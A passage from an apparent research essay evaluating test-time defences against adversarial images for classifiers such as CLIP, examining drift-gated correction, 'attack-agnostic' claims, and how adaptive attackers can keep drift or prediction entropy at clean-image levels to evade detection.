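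L(x + δ, y) − λ · max(0, drift of (x + δ) − 0.85),

averaging the drift over many draws of the noise. The second term penalises the attack only while the drift is above the threshold. If the attack gets below it, the image goes to undefended CLIP, which classified almost none of the attacked images correctly. A gate thus gives the attacker two ways to win: evade detection, or trigger the correction and defeat it. Correcting every image removes the first of these but costs much more clean accuracy.

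These results don't show how hard such an attack would be, but one finding suggests that adversarial images don't necessarily drift far. In two versions of CLIP with adversarial training, they drifted about as much as clean images and the gate was of no use, and detection worked only in models that were already easy to fool.

### What do "attack-agnostic" claims establish?

Researchers use this phrase and similar ones to describe several properties. A method may use a formula that contains no information about the attack, as FSU does, or train only on clean data, as closed-loop control does. Neither property shows that the method works against attacks its designers did not try.

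The ABNN paper claims that its method needs no prior assumptions about the type of attack. Evidence for such a claim comes from testing a finished defence on a different type of attack. ABNN's advantage over an adversarially trained defence under the sticker attack supports the claim, but for only one additional type.

Another approach is to look for a property that all attacks share. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, compared several attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found that networks usually misclassify adversarial images with high confidence, and so with low entropy, and that stronger attacks lead to lower entropy. Their defence alters the image first to raise the prediction's entropy and then to lower it, adjusting the strength of both steps to the entropy it observes. They present this as a way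 to make networks robust to unseen attacks.

The link between strength and entropy follows partly from the definitions. Ma and colleagues measure an attack's strength by the classification loss, and greater confidence in the wrong answer raises the loss and lowers the entropy. With two classes, a network that gives the wrong class a probability of 90% has a loss of 2.3 and an entropy of 0.33. At 99%, the loss is 4.6 and the entropy is 0.06.

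The attacker can also choose whether entropy is low. PGD produces confident mistakes because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, while an attack that stops at the decision boundary produces uncertain ones. Ma and colleagues' plots include attacks with higher entropy. An attacker who knows that a defence relies on low entropy can add a term to the attack that keeps entropy at a typical value for clean images. Patterns in existing attacks come from attacking networks that did not test for them, and an attacker has no reason to preserve a pattern once a defence tests for it.
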